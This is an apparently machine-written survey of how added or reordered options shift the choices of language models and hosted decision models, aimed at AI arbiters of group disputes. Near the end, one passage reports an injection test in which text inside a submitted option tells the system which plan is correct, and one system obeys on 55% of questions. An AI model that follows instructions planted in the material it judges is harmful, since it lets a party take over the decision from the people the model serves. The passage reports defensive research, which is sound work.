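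Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran the broadest test of newer models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In June 2026 they gave 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, a choice between two investment portfolios with different expected returns and levels of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower expected return and higher risk than either of the others, so it wasn't a decoy for either one. A model that counted pairwise wins would have given both originals the same two extra points.

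If *D* is the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios, the score for one comparison is 2/(1 + exp(|*D*|)). A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, as Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. For a model that had been split 50:50, the favoured portfolio's new share is 1 minus half the score. The table shows this share for some of the models' average scores. The position score measures how evenly a model chose between two identical portfolios, with 0 meaning it always picked the one in the same place on the list.

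| Model | Position score | Independence score | What a 50:50 split would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 54:46 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.09 | 0.82 | 59:41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.80 | 60:40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.59 | 71:29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 75:25 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 84:16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.30 | 85:15 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 94:6 |

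The third portfolio affected every model's choices. The score ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether the third portfolio consistently helped the safer or the riskier one. For some commercial models, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the odds from repeated answers, and random variation alone would lower those scores. They read Gemma 4's odds directly from the model, so random variation can't explain its score, which is the lowest in the table.

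Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models with the strongest position bias also have the least stable odds, but their figures support this only slightly. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.24 across all 12 models, and Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both go against the pattern.

A model's decisiveness may matter more, at least among the models with public weights. The same difference in value between two portfolios changes Gemma 4's log odds almost forty times as much as it changes Llama 3.1 (8B)'s, so a small change in how a model values an option affects Gemma 4's odds much more.

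The models were otherwise consistent. When one of two portfolios was better on both attributes, every model favoured it, and the models rarely had circular rankings, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Adding the third portfolio affected how strongly a model preferred one of the original two more than it affected which one it preferred. A third option is therefore most likely to change a model's choice when the model is nearly indifferent between the first two, as an arbiter might be between plans A and B. All 12 models had to answer immediately with a single letter, so the results don't show how they would choose if they could reason first.

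### Context effects without a third option

One of the few studies that does test reasoning is Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, which reports that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduces context effects. But "context" has a different meaning there. Every question offered exactly two options, a standard product and a premium one, and the researchers varied only the introduction. They used five pairs of cues:

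- The shopper is considering an upgrade, or replacing something routine.
- The shop's page is a curated selection, or a comparison sorted by price.
- The money comes from a gift card, or from a bank account.
- The purchase is a treat, or an ordinary one.
- The shopper is thinking about enjoying the product, or about the practical trade-offs.

Nobody added or removed an option, so these aren't menu effects, and the results don't establish whether a larger model or a reasoning model would resist plan D.

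They do show that wording can easily tip a close choice. Across 12 models, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product with the first cue in each pair as with the second. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen 3 models and significantly increased it in two.

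The cues mattered most when a model had no strong preference without them, which matches Buchanan and Foster's result. Earlier questions also influenced the models' choices. When Sun and colleagues put eight unanswered shopping questions before a neutral one, the models chose the premium product 49% of the time if all eight had practical cues and 74% if all eight had pleasure-related ones. An arbiter that handled several disputes in one conversation could similarly be influenced by the earlier ones.

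A common explanation of human menu effects is that context changes which attribute people pay attention to. Sun and colleagues tested for this in language models by slightly varying price and quality and measuring how strongly each affected the choice. The pleasure-related cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. The models' choices moved in the same direction as people's, but generally without the change in attention thought to cause this in people. A remedy that works for people by redirecting their attention may therefore not work for a language model.

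### A preference for the middle of the list

Listing order is a particular problem for tests of the compromise effect. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose the strongest résumé or the best wall colour for a child's room. It grouped the options into four levels of quality and presented them in every order. The models tended to pick the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor.

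When models favoured a later option out of three, it was often the second. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in one of the poorer groups when Yin and colleagues set the model to minimise random variation. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour 83% of the time in another poorer group. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the middle résumé at three of the four quality levels. Llama 3 8B had no such preference, and in one group of colours it chose the first and last equally often and never the middle.

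Suppose a tester lists the council's plans by how much they favour the families, in the order E, A, B. Plan A is then in the middle both by score and by position in the list. A system that always picks the second item would choose A regardless of the scores, and the tester would wrongly report a compromise effect.

Using all six orders helps because each plan is in the middle twice, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the system splits 40:60 between A and B when they are the only plans, but always picks the middle item when there are three. Over the six orders, each plan gets a third of the choices. A's share of the choices going to A or B therefore rises from 40% to 50%, even though the system chose among the three plans by position alone, regardless of which was the compromise.

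A better test uses two menus of three plans, each shown in every order. Both menus include A and B. The first adds plan E, which favours the families even more than A does, and the second adds a plan that favours the older residents even more than B does. A real compromise effect would raise A's share in the first menu and B's share in the second, while a habit of picking the plan listed in the middle would give A and B equal shares in both menus.

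The same habit of always picking the middle candidate couldn't by itself produce Valkanova and Yordanov's attraction effect. Over all six orders, a recruiter with this habit would choose the target a third of the time, so adding a decoy would reduce the target's share if it started near one half. A more complicated interaction between order and quality remains possible.

A preference for options in a certain position is fairly harmless if the model uses it only to break ties, but Yin and colleagues give an example in which it hides a real preference. A model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It picks *a* from the order (*a*, *b*) and *b* from the order (*b*, *a*), so it appears indifferent. If its valuations also vary randomly from run to run, by up to 0.4 in either direction, it picks *b* in 62.5% of runs over the two orders, which reveals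 its preference for *b*.

Yin and colleagues tested this by increasing the random variation in the models' answers. With minimal variation, the models chose between pairs of colours almost entirely by position in all 12 combinations of model and quality level. With more variation, they showed a significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12. In those eight, the order had been leading the model to choose its less preferred colour.

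Newer models have order effects too, but in different directions. Most of the open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured the first of two identical portfolios. In one experiment in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two software tools in 74% of trials. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents had large position effects, which differed from model to model. A tester therefore can't apply the same order correction to every arbiter.

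Models choosing from a long list usually favor the earliest items. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which gave models up to 160 candidates, most models chose heavily from the front of the list. They did so even when the researchers reversed the numbering, so they were responding to the order and not to low numbers. If a council gave such a model 200 proposals, inserting a few hopeless ones at the top could change the result by pushing the others down.

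### One candidate's strengths and two groups' claims

A nurse's two qualifications belong to the same person, so a recruiter who accepts less of one for more of the other is trading one benefit to the hospital for another. None of the decoy experiments above required a model to weigh one group's loss against another's gain, so they can't show how large the menu effect would be when a model arbitrates between groups.

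The hiring experiments probably also used an unusually sensitive case. If (3,6) and (6,3) were two groups' ratings, the additive, Least Misery and Nash product rules would all treat them as equal. Plans A and B, rated (90,40) and (60,60), give a model more basis for choosing because their totals and minimums differ. A model that consistently protected the worse-off group would choose B whether or not plan D was on the list, and would look more stable than the recruiters did. But a model that favored neither the highest total nor the highest minimum consistently could look less stable, because a third plan might affect which principle it applied.

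The way a model processes a table of numbers may well carry over to choices between groups. If it counts pairwise wins, or compares each number with the others in its column, it could do the same whether the columns hold years of experience or residents' scores. The effects of list order don't depend on what the options are about either, and they appeared with résumés, colours, portfolios and software tools.

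Some research has tested added options in moral conflicts, but those options were serious proposals. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people and 15 models dilemmas with four possible answers, including a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem. People chose one of these two about 60% of the time, whether a human or GPT-5 had written them. The models chose one of them 41% of the time when a human had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had.

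Choosing a new option because it is better doesn't violate any of the consistency conditions. The two sets of alternatives also belonged to different dilemmas, so GPT-5's alternatives may have suited their dilemmas better. But the human participants saw the same dilemmas and showed almost no difference. If the models do favour machine-written compromises, a group that drafts its proposal with an AI system would have an advantage with an AI arbiter that it wouldn't have with a human one.

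## A hosted decision model tested for dependence on its option list

The experiments with recruiters and investors show that a third option can change a language model's choice, but they don't establish why. In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues ran a larger and more tightly controlled test on Jev, a commercial *decision model* that the company TypeSafe hosts on its own servers. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text.

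The task was text classification, not arbitration. For example, Jev matched a customer's message to one of a bank's standard topics, or a news story to its subject. Nobody gained or lost by the choice, and every text had one right label. The study is relevant to arbitration because its method separates menu effects from random variation, and because its results suggest something about what causes menu effects.

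Before the main run, Rajput and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, texts, analysis code and the options they would add, so they couldn't pick the most striking results afterwards. The study took 299,463 calls to the model and cost less than seven dollars.

### Measuring a shift in the odds

For each text, a preliminary run identified the right label's strongest rival, meaning the wrong label with the highest average probability. The researchers then measured how an added option changed the balance between these two labels:

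1. They divided the right label's probability by the rival's and took the natural logarithm, which gives the *log-odds*. Probabilities of 70% and 30% give 0.85, and equal probabilities give 0. (Jev rounds to whole percentages and sometimes returns zero, so they first added half a point to each.)
2. They asked once with the right label before the rival and once with it after, and averaged the two results, so that a general pull towards one position would cancel out.
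3. They did the same with a third option on the list. The difference between the two log-odds is the shift.
4. They ran every list twice, to find out how much the log-odds varied when nothing had changed.

The second step matters because it is hard to predict which position in the list the model will favour. TypeSafe's documentation warns of a bias towards the first option, but *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) measured a bias towards the second, of about two percentage points on one set of texts and six on another.

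The fourth step allows the researchers to subtract noise. Random variation makes two lists differ even if the added option has no effect, and it inflates the average squared shift by the noise variance of both lists. Two runs of the *same* list differ only by noise, and their squared difference is on average twice that list's variance. So the researchers calculated

> excess = shift² − (*n*₂² + *n*₃²)/2,

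where *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the differences between repeated runs of the two-option and three-option lists. Suppose the true shift is 0.30 and each list has a noise variance of 0.01. The squared shift averages 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, and each squared repeat difference averages 0.02. The subtraction leaves 0.09, whose square root is the true 0.30. The study's main figure is the square root of the average excess, which gives the typical size of the shifts in either direction.

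A shift of *x* *nats* multiplies the odds by e^*x*, so a shift of 0.3 nats multiplies them by 1.35. If the right label had 70% and the rival 30%, that shift would move the right label to 76% or 63%, depending on the direction. The invented effect of plan D on the council's recommendations was 0.65 nats.

The researchers measured shifts only on the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where Jev gave both labels at least 5%. Jev is also least stable in other ways when decisions are close. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had Jev compare pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 37% of pairs where Jev gave its choice less than 50%, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where it gave its choice more than 95%.

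### What one added option changed

Every kind of added option moved the odds by more than the noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats in the same comparisons.

| Added option | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average shift towards the right label (nats) | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
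| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

The sizes cover the two main datasets, bank messages and requests to a digital assistant. The last column covers all the bank messages, including the easy ones. Repeating an unchanged list altered about 1% of top choices. In close decisions, adding a paraphrase changed the top choice 31% of the time, and the other additions changed it 14% to 16% of the time. A shift of 0.20 nats turns an even split into 55:45, and 0.52 nats turns it into 63:37.

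The unrelated label received only about 0.1% of the probability. When adding it moved the odds between the original labels from 50:50 to 55:45, one of them must therefore have gained about five percentage points, which violates regularity. Rajput and colleagues left a direct test of regularity to later work, but their figures imply violations on at least some texts.

The direction of the shifts suggests a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. Adding a label that resembled the rival moved the odds towards the right label, so the added label drew probability mainly from the rival. An attraction effect would have helped the rival. Adding a label similar to the right one had no detectable effect on average. But a true decoy is worse than its target on known attributes, and topic labels have no such attributes. The study is therefore better evidence about near-copies such as plan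 N than about dominated options such as plan D.

Two other studies support the basic finding. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried ten irrelevant options on each question, in several positions. On 10.9% of questions, at least one of these additions moved Jev's answer to a different original option. Sending the same question unchanged an equal number of times moved the answer on 5.1% of questions, so nearly half of the 10.9% could be noise. For Mercury Decide, a competing model, the figures were 16.0% and 1.5%.

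Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, took lists with several correct answers and deleted the one Jev had ranked highest. If the odds among the remaining options had stayed fixed, the average probability of the next correct answer would have risen to 77%, 80% and 72% on three datasets. It rose to 72%, 67% and 71%. These are averages, so opposite shifts on individual questions could have cancelled out.

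Average accuracy also hides such changes. In Rajput and colleagues' study, Jev was right 85.5% of the time with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, found the same pattern when they reordered options. They asked Jev 1,700 hard questions with the options in eight different orders, and also asked them eight times with the options in the same order. Accuracy varied by less than two percentage points between orders, but the share of questions on which Jev changed its answer was 26 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition. New errors and new correct answers almost balanced out, but the order of the options could still change the outcome for people affected by a single decision.

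Long lists distorted the odds much more. When the researchers padded the two labels with unrelated ones, the odds typically shifted by 0.26 nats with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of one nat changes a 70% probability to 86% or 46%, depending on its direction. The unrelated padding also pushed the odds against the right label on average and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Padding from the same subject shifted the odds less, by 0.80 nats at 255 options. A council with two hundred written proposals would therefore have good reason to remove the irrelevant ones before consulting a model like this.

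### Two predictions about a paraphrase

The paraphrase in the table is a clone, or close to one, and two theories of choice differ on what effect adding a clone should have. Under Luce's rule, adding a copy of the rival reduces the probability of both original labels by the same proportion.

The alternative is *elimination by aspects*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. The chooser picks a feature, with important features more likely to be picked, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. The rival and its paraphrase have the same features, so whatever eliminates one eliminates the other. The right label wins as often as before, and the two wordings split the remaining wins equally.

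| Average probability | Right label | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's prediction | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev's result lies between the predictions of Luce's rule and elimination by aspects. The right label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the rival's paraphrase received only about a third of the two wordings' combined share, not the predicted half. Luce's rule predicts no change in the odds between the right label and the original rival, but they moved 53% as far as elimination by aspects predicts.

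*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) offers a model for such intermediate cases. In the red bus / blue bus problem, suppose a traveller is at first equally likely to choose a train or the red bus. When the blue bus is added, the model allows the train any probability between one third, the value under Luce's rule, and one half. But it gives the two buses equal shares, so it can't account for the unequal split in Jev's results.

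That split may arise because a chooser compares near-copies on the few details in which they differ. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the better of two near-copies then wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. The options' positions in the list could also explain it. Munot gave Jev five identical copies of a correct answer, distinguished only by random names and their places in the list. On average, the highest probability exceeded the lowest by 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In Rajput and colleagues' test, the paraphrase also moved the odds further when listed first (0.57 nats) than when listed last (0.36).

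For the council, the intermediate result is close to the dangerous one. Suppose an arbiter chooses B 60% of the time and A 40%. Under Luce's rule, adding an exact copy of B would leave B ahead of A. If the copy instead took a third of B's share and none of A's, A and B would tie at 40%. An opponent of B would then need only a slightly more attractive copy to put A ahead.

### Separate scoring and joint scoring

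To look for the cause, the researchers ran the same tests on two small open models. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities. For the other, a language model called Qwen3.5-4B-Base, they put the whole list in the prompt and measured the probability that the model would produce each label.

| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option (nats) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
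| Accuracy on close decisions, 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| The same with 255 options, unrelated padding | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |
| The same with 255 options, same-subject padding first | 59.2% | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Scoring each option separately kept the odds almost fixed, and reading the whole list changed them most. Jev was in between, and its accuracy held up best on long lists.

When an option is added to Kev-4B's list, the ratio between the probabilities of any two existing options can change only if the addition alters their scores. The options share one total, and an added option increases that total for all of them alike, so the ratio otherwise stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) instead attributes such shifts to the *softmax*, the formula that turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, because it makes all the options compete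 for the same total.

Teng and colleagues use a theorem of Luce's to show that the converse also holds. If a system gives every option a positive probability, ignores the order of the list and keeps the odds between any two options the same on every menu, it must be equivalent to a softmax over scores that each depend on only one option. They built Prism-1 this way. It processes all the options at once but prevents the computation for each option from using the text of any other.

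They then removed this block while keeping the model and training data the same. With the block, adding an irrelevant option had never moved Prism-1's answer from one original option to another. Without it, this happened on 3.5% of questions with one underlying language model and 1.3% with another. This is better evidence of the block's effect than the comparison between Jev, Kev-4B and Qwen, which also differ in training.

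Jev's behaviour fits joint scoring. Options with almost no probability still changed the odds, even when the researchers replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved their text into descriptions. But adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the right label's average probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the dependence is confined to the options within one question. Joint scoring remains an inference because TypeSafe has not published Jev's full design.

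### The price of asking about each option alone

Rajput and colleagues found that Jev's dependence on the option list almost disappeared when they asked it a separate yes/no question about each option and took the one with the highest probability of "yes". Adding an option never changed the log ratio of two options' yes-probabilities by more than about 0.02, even with 128 options.

But the remedy picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than a single question with the whole list. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the single question. This is probably because several labels can each seem correct in isolation. If a customer writes that a card has disappeared, "lost card" and "stolen card" might both get a confident yes, whereas seeing them in a list can lead the model to look for the detail that separates them.

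Other work suggests that the accuracy lost by scoring options separately depends on how a system produces the scores. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models without further training. Separate scoring alone gave an average accuracy of 63.3%. Accuracy rose to 69.0% when the researchers used those scores to make a shortlist and then had the model compare the shortlisted options side by side, with each option appearing once in every position.

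Training can remove most of the loss in performance. Teng and colleagues trained Prism-1 and an ordinary list-reading version on the same 9,100 questions. Prism-1 scored 79.5% to the ordinary version's 80.4% with one language model, and 78.0% to 77.9% with the other. It did about four points worse with each model on a set of tasks missing from the training data.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had 14 decision models judge written responses, either side by side or separately with a checklist of nine to twelve yes/no questions. The checklist raised the accuracy of several weaker models by 8 to 17 points on one test. For Jev, it lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 85.2% on that test and raised it from 81.7% to 83.0% on another. Both changes are much smaller than 8.7 points, although the task was also different.

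### Separate scores for a fair compromise

Nobody can calculate such a loss for the council, because there is no answer key for the choice between A and B. If the council has settled on the additive, Nash product or Least Misery rule, separate scoring loses nothing in principle, since each of these rules scores a plan from its own ratings. The arbiter can estimate every group's rating of each plan in isolation, on a fixed scale, and a formula can combine those ratings into the plan's score. Adding plan D then doesn't change the scores of A and B.

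A single question such as "Is this plan a fair compromise?" would be much less suitable. Plans A and B might both get a confident yes, and a small difference in wording could decide between them. The question also leaves the standard of fairness to the model. Presenting the plans together might help the model take into account that under B the families lose 30 points and the older residents gain 20, but it could also let plan D influence the result.

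The shortlist method protects the choice from hopeless options on a long list, but not from a decoy on a short one. Huang and colleagues' version keeps at least three candidates whenever there are that many, so A, B and D would all reach the side-by-side comparison.

Separate scoring does protect against a cruder kind of manipulation, in which a group uses the text of its submitted plan to tell the AI system that plan A is the correct choice. When Teng and colleagues added options with messages of this kind, Jev switched to the option named in the message on 3.9% of questions, and one of the other systems did so on 55%. Prism-1 never did, because the message could not affect another option's score. Praise for a plan in its own text could still raise that plan's score.

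Some standards of fairness need the whole menu. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares what each group gets with the best result available to it, which an arbiter can't work out from one plan. Teng and colleagues likewise say that separate scoring works less well for tasks in which the other options define the answer, as with "none of the above". An arbiter could first find each group's best available result and then score every plan against those figures. An extreme plan such as E would still affect the choice between A and B, but only through a number that both groups can check.

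## Language models choosing for two people with conflicting ratings

A group recommender takes each member's ratings and picks something for the whole group. Unlike a recruiter or a topic classifier, it has to satisfy people who want different things. In 1998, McCarthy and Anagnost described MusicFX, which chose radio stations for whoever was in a fitness centre, as a "group preference arbitration" system. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* that few group recommenders are in real use today. But a chatbot can do the same job if somebody pastes in the ratings and asks for a recommendation.

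### Who chooses the rule

In August 2026, Du tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus make a joint choice for two people. Each task gave both people's ratings of five options and asked the model to pick one. Du used 2,000 sets of ratings, or *profiles*. Half contained random whole numbers from 0 to 10, and half came from pairs of people who had rated the same five films on the website MovieLens. In 1,200 profiles, the additive rule and the Least Misery rule picked different options. The other 800 were controls in which the two rules agreed.

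Each model saw every profile under three conditions, which produced 18,000 responses:

- **Unspecified.** The user asked for a recommendation without saying who should decide how to combine the ratings.
- **Retained.** The user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask first if reasonable approaches led to different choices.
- **Delegated.** The user let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

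The table covers the 1,200 profiles on which the rules disagreed. In cells with two figures, the first is the percentage of recommendations that matched the additive winner and the second the percentage that matched the Least Misery winner.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option, unspecified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option, retained | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
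| Recommended one option, delegated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random ratings, unspecified | 95.5 / 4.5 | 43.9 / 54.2 | 59.2 / 40.8 |
| Film ratings, unspecified | 55.6 / 44.4 | 26.9 / 73.1 | 60.9 / 39.1 |
| Random ratings, delegated | 79.2 / 20.7 | 52.8 / 44.7 | 81.0 / 18.2 |
| Film ratings, delegated | 58.3 / 41.7 | 40.5 / 59.5 | 86.0 / 14.0 |

When the users kept the decision for themselves, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. Under the same instruction, when both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%, so the models weren't reluctant to answer in general.

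Without that instruction, the models usually settled the question themselves, in different ways. Poor arithmetic can't explain the differences. When Du named a rule and asked the models to apply it to 250 of the profiles, all 1,500 answers were correct.

Du also sent 250 profiles twice with an identical prompt. GPT changed its choice on 8.0% of them, Claude on 20.4% and Qwen on 10.0%. Claude and Qwen therefore weren't choosing between the two rules at random. If Claude had a 44% chance of picking the additive winner on every profile, two runs would disagree about half the time, so on most profiles it must have favored one choice fairly reliably. The ratings of the two leading options could explain this, but so could the three other options.

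The study can't separate these possibilities, because Du didn't vary the menu. No profile appeared with an option added, removed or replaced.

### Explanations that don't settle the matter

A model's explanation of how it chose may not be reliable. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four smaller models four people's ratings of 25, 50 or 75 numbered items. They asked the models to list the ten best items for the group and explain their procedure to a layperson.

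Three of the models produced lists that most resembled the additive ranking. The fourth, Gemma 3, was closer to a rule that looks for the highest rating from any single member. Many explanations said that the model had averaged the ratings, which gives the same order as adding them when everybody has rated everything. But the models also gave reasons that neither calculation involves:

| Reason given | Model | 25 items | 50 items | 75 items |
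|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, without saying how the model measured it | Llama 3.1 | 76% | 56% | 23% |
| Similarity between users or items | Llama 3.1 | 26% | 43% | 75% |
| Diversity of the list | Mistral NeMo | 11% | 36% | 64% |

The items had no titles or descriptions, so a model could only have judged their diversity from the ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may really have been mixing several procedures, since their lists also moved away from the additive ranking as the number of items grew. Different groups were used for each number of items, so this wasn't a test of adding items to an existing menu. Still, a council shouldn't treat a model's statement that it averaged the scores as proof that plan D had no influence.

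### No published test of a dispute

A search of arXiv and the web found no experiment that tests whether adding an option changes an AI's recommendation in a dispute. The search did not cover research on legal verdicts or bargaining rules, where such an experiment might exist.

None of the closest studies tests how decoys affect a choice made for two people with conflicting ratings. Valkanova and Yordanov added decoys, but their recruiter chose for one employer. Hale and Gratch had people play a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey, and studied how mediators handled emotion and trade-offs. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) varied the cause of the dispute and the mediator's expertise.

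Research on human groups comes a little closer. *Biases in Group Decisions* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which groups seated around a table chose between job applicants. A decoy affected the groups' choices, more strongly when the members were responsible for the person they chose. But the members judged applicants on a work sample and their promise for promotion, and didn't divide gains and losses among themselves.

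### Two decoys in a published profile

Du's design needs only a small change to become a menu test. One of the published profiles has these ratings:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C and Least Misery picks D, so D could win here, unlike the council's plan D. Option D dominates B and E, but C doesn't, because the first person prefers both to C. B and E are therefore already decoys for D. Both C and D dominate A, so A gives neither an advantage.

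When delegated the decision, GPT and Qwen chose C, while Claude chose D. Claude's stated reason was that it had maximised the lowest rating. That may be true, but an attraction effect would also have favoured D, and the choice from this menu doesn't show which explanation is right.

Random ratings don't prevent this problem. Of the 121 possible pairs of whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, D alone dominates 14 and C alone dominates nine, so a randomly drawn option is more likely to be a decoy for D. A researcher could check Du's existing responses to see whether models chose an option more often when it had more decoys. But options with more decoys also tend to have higher ratings, so a proper test has to change the decoys while keeping the two contenders fixed.

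The *mirror menu* does this by keeping A, C and D and replacing B and E with F, rated (1,8), and G, rated (0,7). C dominates both F and G, but D dominates neither because the second person prefers them to D. The two menus are the same length, as in the moral-choice experiments on people.

| Arbiter | Original menu, decoys for D | Mirror menu, decoys for C |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | C | C |
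| Least Misery, Nash product or Kalai–Smorodinsky | D | D |
| Borda, with half a point for a tie | D, by 6 to 5 | C, by 6.5 to 4.5 |
| Additive rule after stretching each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 | D, by 1.29 to 1.25 | C, by 1.25 to 1.00 |
| Attraction effect | D gains | C gains |
| Similarity effect | C gains | D gains |
| Habit of choosing one place on the list | No difference over all orders | No difference over all orders |

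The second person's ratings run from 2 to 9 in the original menu and from 4 to 9 in the mirror menu, where D's 4 becomes that person's worst available result. An arbiter that judges each rating against the others on the menu will therefore switch from D to C, even if it adds the adjusted ratings correctly.

A switch from D to C would show that the decoys matter but not why, because Borda counting, rescaling and an attraction effect all predict it. To check whether the model is counting ranks, a tester can change F from (1,8) to (1,6) and G from (0,7) to (0,5). Both people's rankings stay the same, so a model that only counts ranks should make the same choice as before.

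A switch in the opposite direction would suggest that the decoys were taking choices from the option they resemble. That could easily happen with F, which is only one point worse than C for one person. Rajput and colleagues found this pattern when they added labels similar to the wrong answer.

### Orders, labels and reruns

Equal menu sizes matter because the number of options itself affects language models' answers. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, accuracy fell as the list grew from five options to 160, mainly because the models became less confident in the right answer while the scores of the competing options stayed fairly stable. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text instead of more options didn't produce this steady decline. Huang and colleagues also found that reordering the options changed a model's answer more often on longer lists, because the model was already less certain. A test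 that compared a two-option menu with a five-option one would mix these effects with the effects of the decoys.

A tester should show each menu in every order, but five options have 120 orders. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, discusses the usual shortcut of rotating the list, which needs only five runs and puts each option in each position once. However, rotation keeps most of the same options next to each other. If F comes just before C in the first list, it does so in four of the five lists, and a model might compare adjacent options more closely.

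Menus of three are simpler because each has only six orders. One menu has C, D and B, and the other has C, D and F. In each matched pair of runs, F should take B's position so that C and D stay in the same places on the list.

The letters labeling the options need shuffling, as well as the order of the options. *GYROval* cites evidence that models may favor a label such as "A" more than the first position, and that this preference can persist when the order is random. Telling a model about the shuffling doesn't remove the bias.

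Du's example also labels the two people "You" and "Other", so the person asking is one of the parties. A model might favour that person or avoid doing so. A test of arbitration should use neutral names or repeat every profile with the roles swapped.

When a test varies one part of a prompt, the rest has to stay the same, because rewording it can also change a model's answers. When Du presented the numerical profiles as choices of restaurant, GPT changed 15.2% of its answers and Qwen 17.6%, well above their rates when the same prompt was simply run again. Claude changed 20.0%, about the same as its rate on identical reruns. Without the reruns, Claude would have looked the most sensitive of the three to the restaurant wording, although there is no sign that the wording affected it.

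For the same reason, a menu test should run each menu at least twice in each order. Two menus, six orders and two runs make 24 responses for each profile. If answers differ between the original and mirror menus no more often than between two runs of the same menu, and switches are about equally common in both directions, the decoys have had no visible effect.

### How many profiles are enough

For each profile, the tester can take the model's most frequent choice across the six orders of each menu. A model follows the decoys if it chooses D when D has the decoy and C when C has it, and goes against them if it does the reverse. Profiles on which it chooses C both times or D both times give no information about the direction of the effect. The tester should report choices of the decoys separately.

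McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would plausibly explain. It divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum.

Suppose the model follows the decoys on 10% of profiles and goes against them on 5%. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* gives the number of profiles needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level:

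> *n* = [(1.96 × √*s* + 0.84 × √(*s* − *g*²)) / *g*]²

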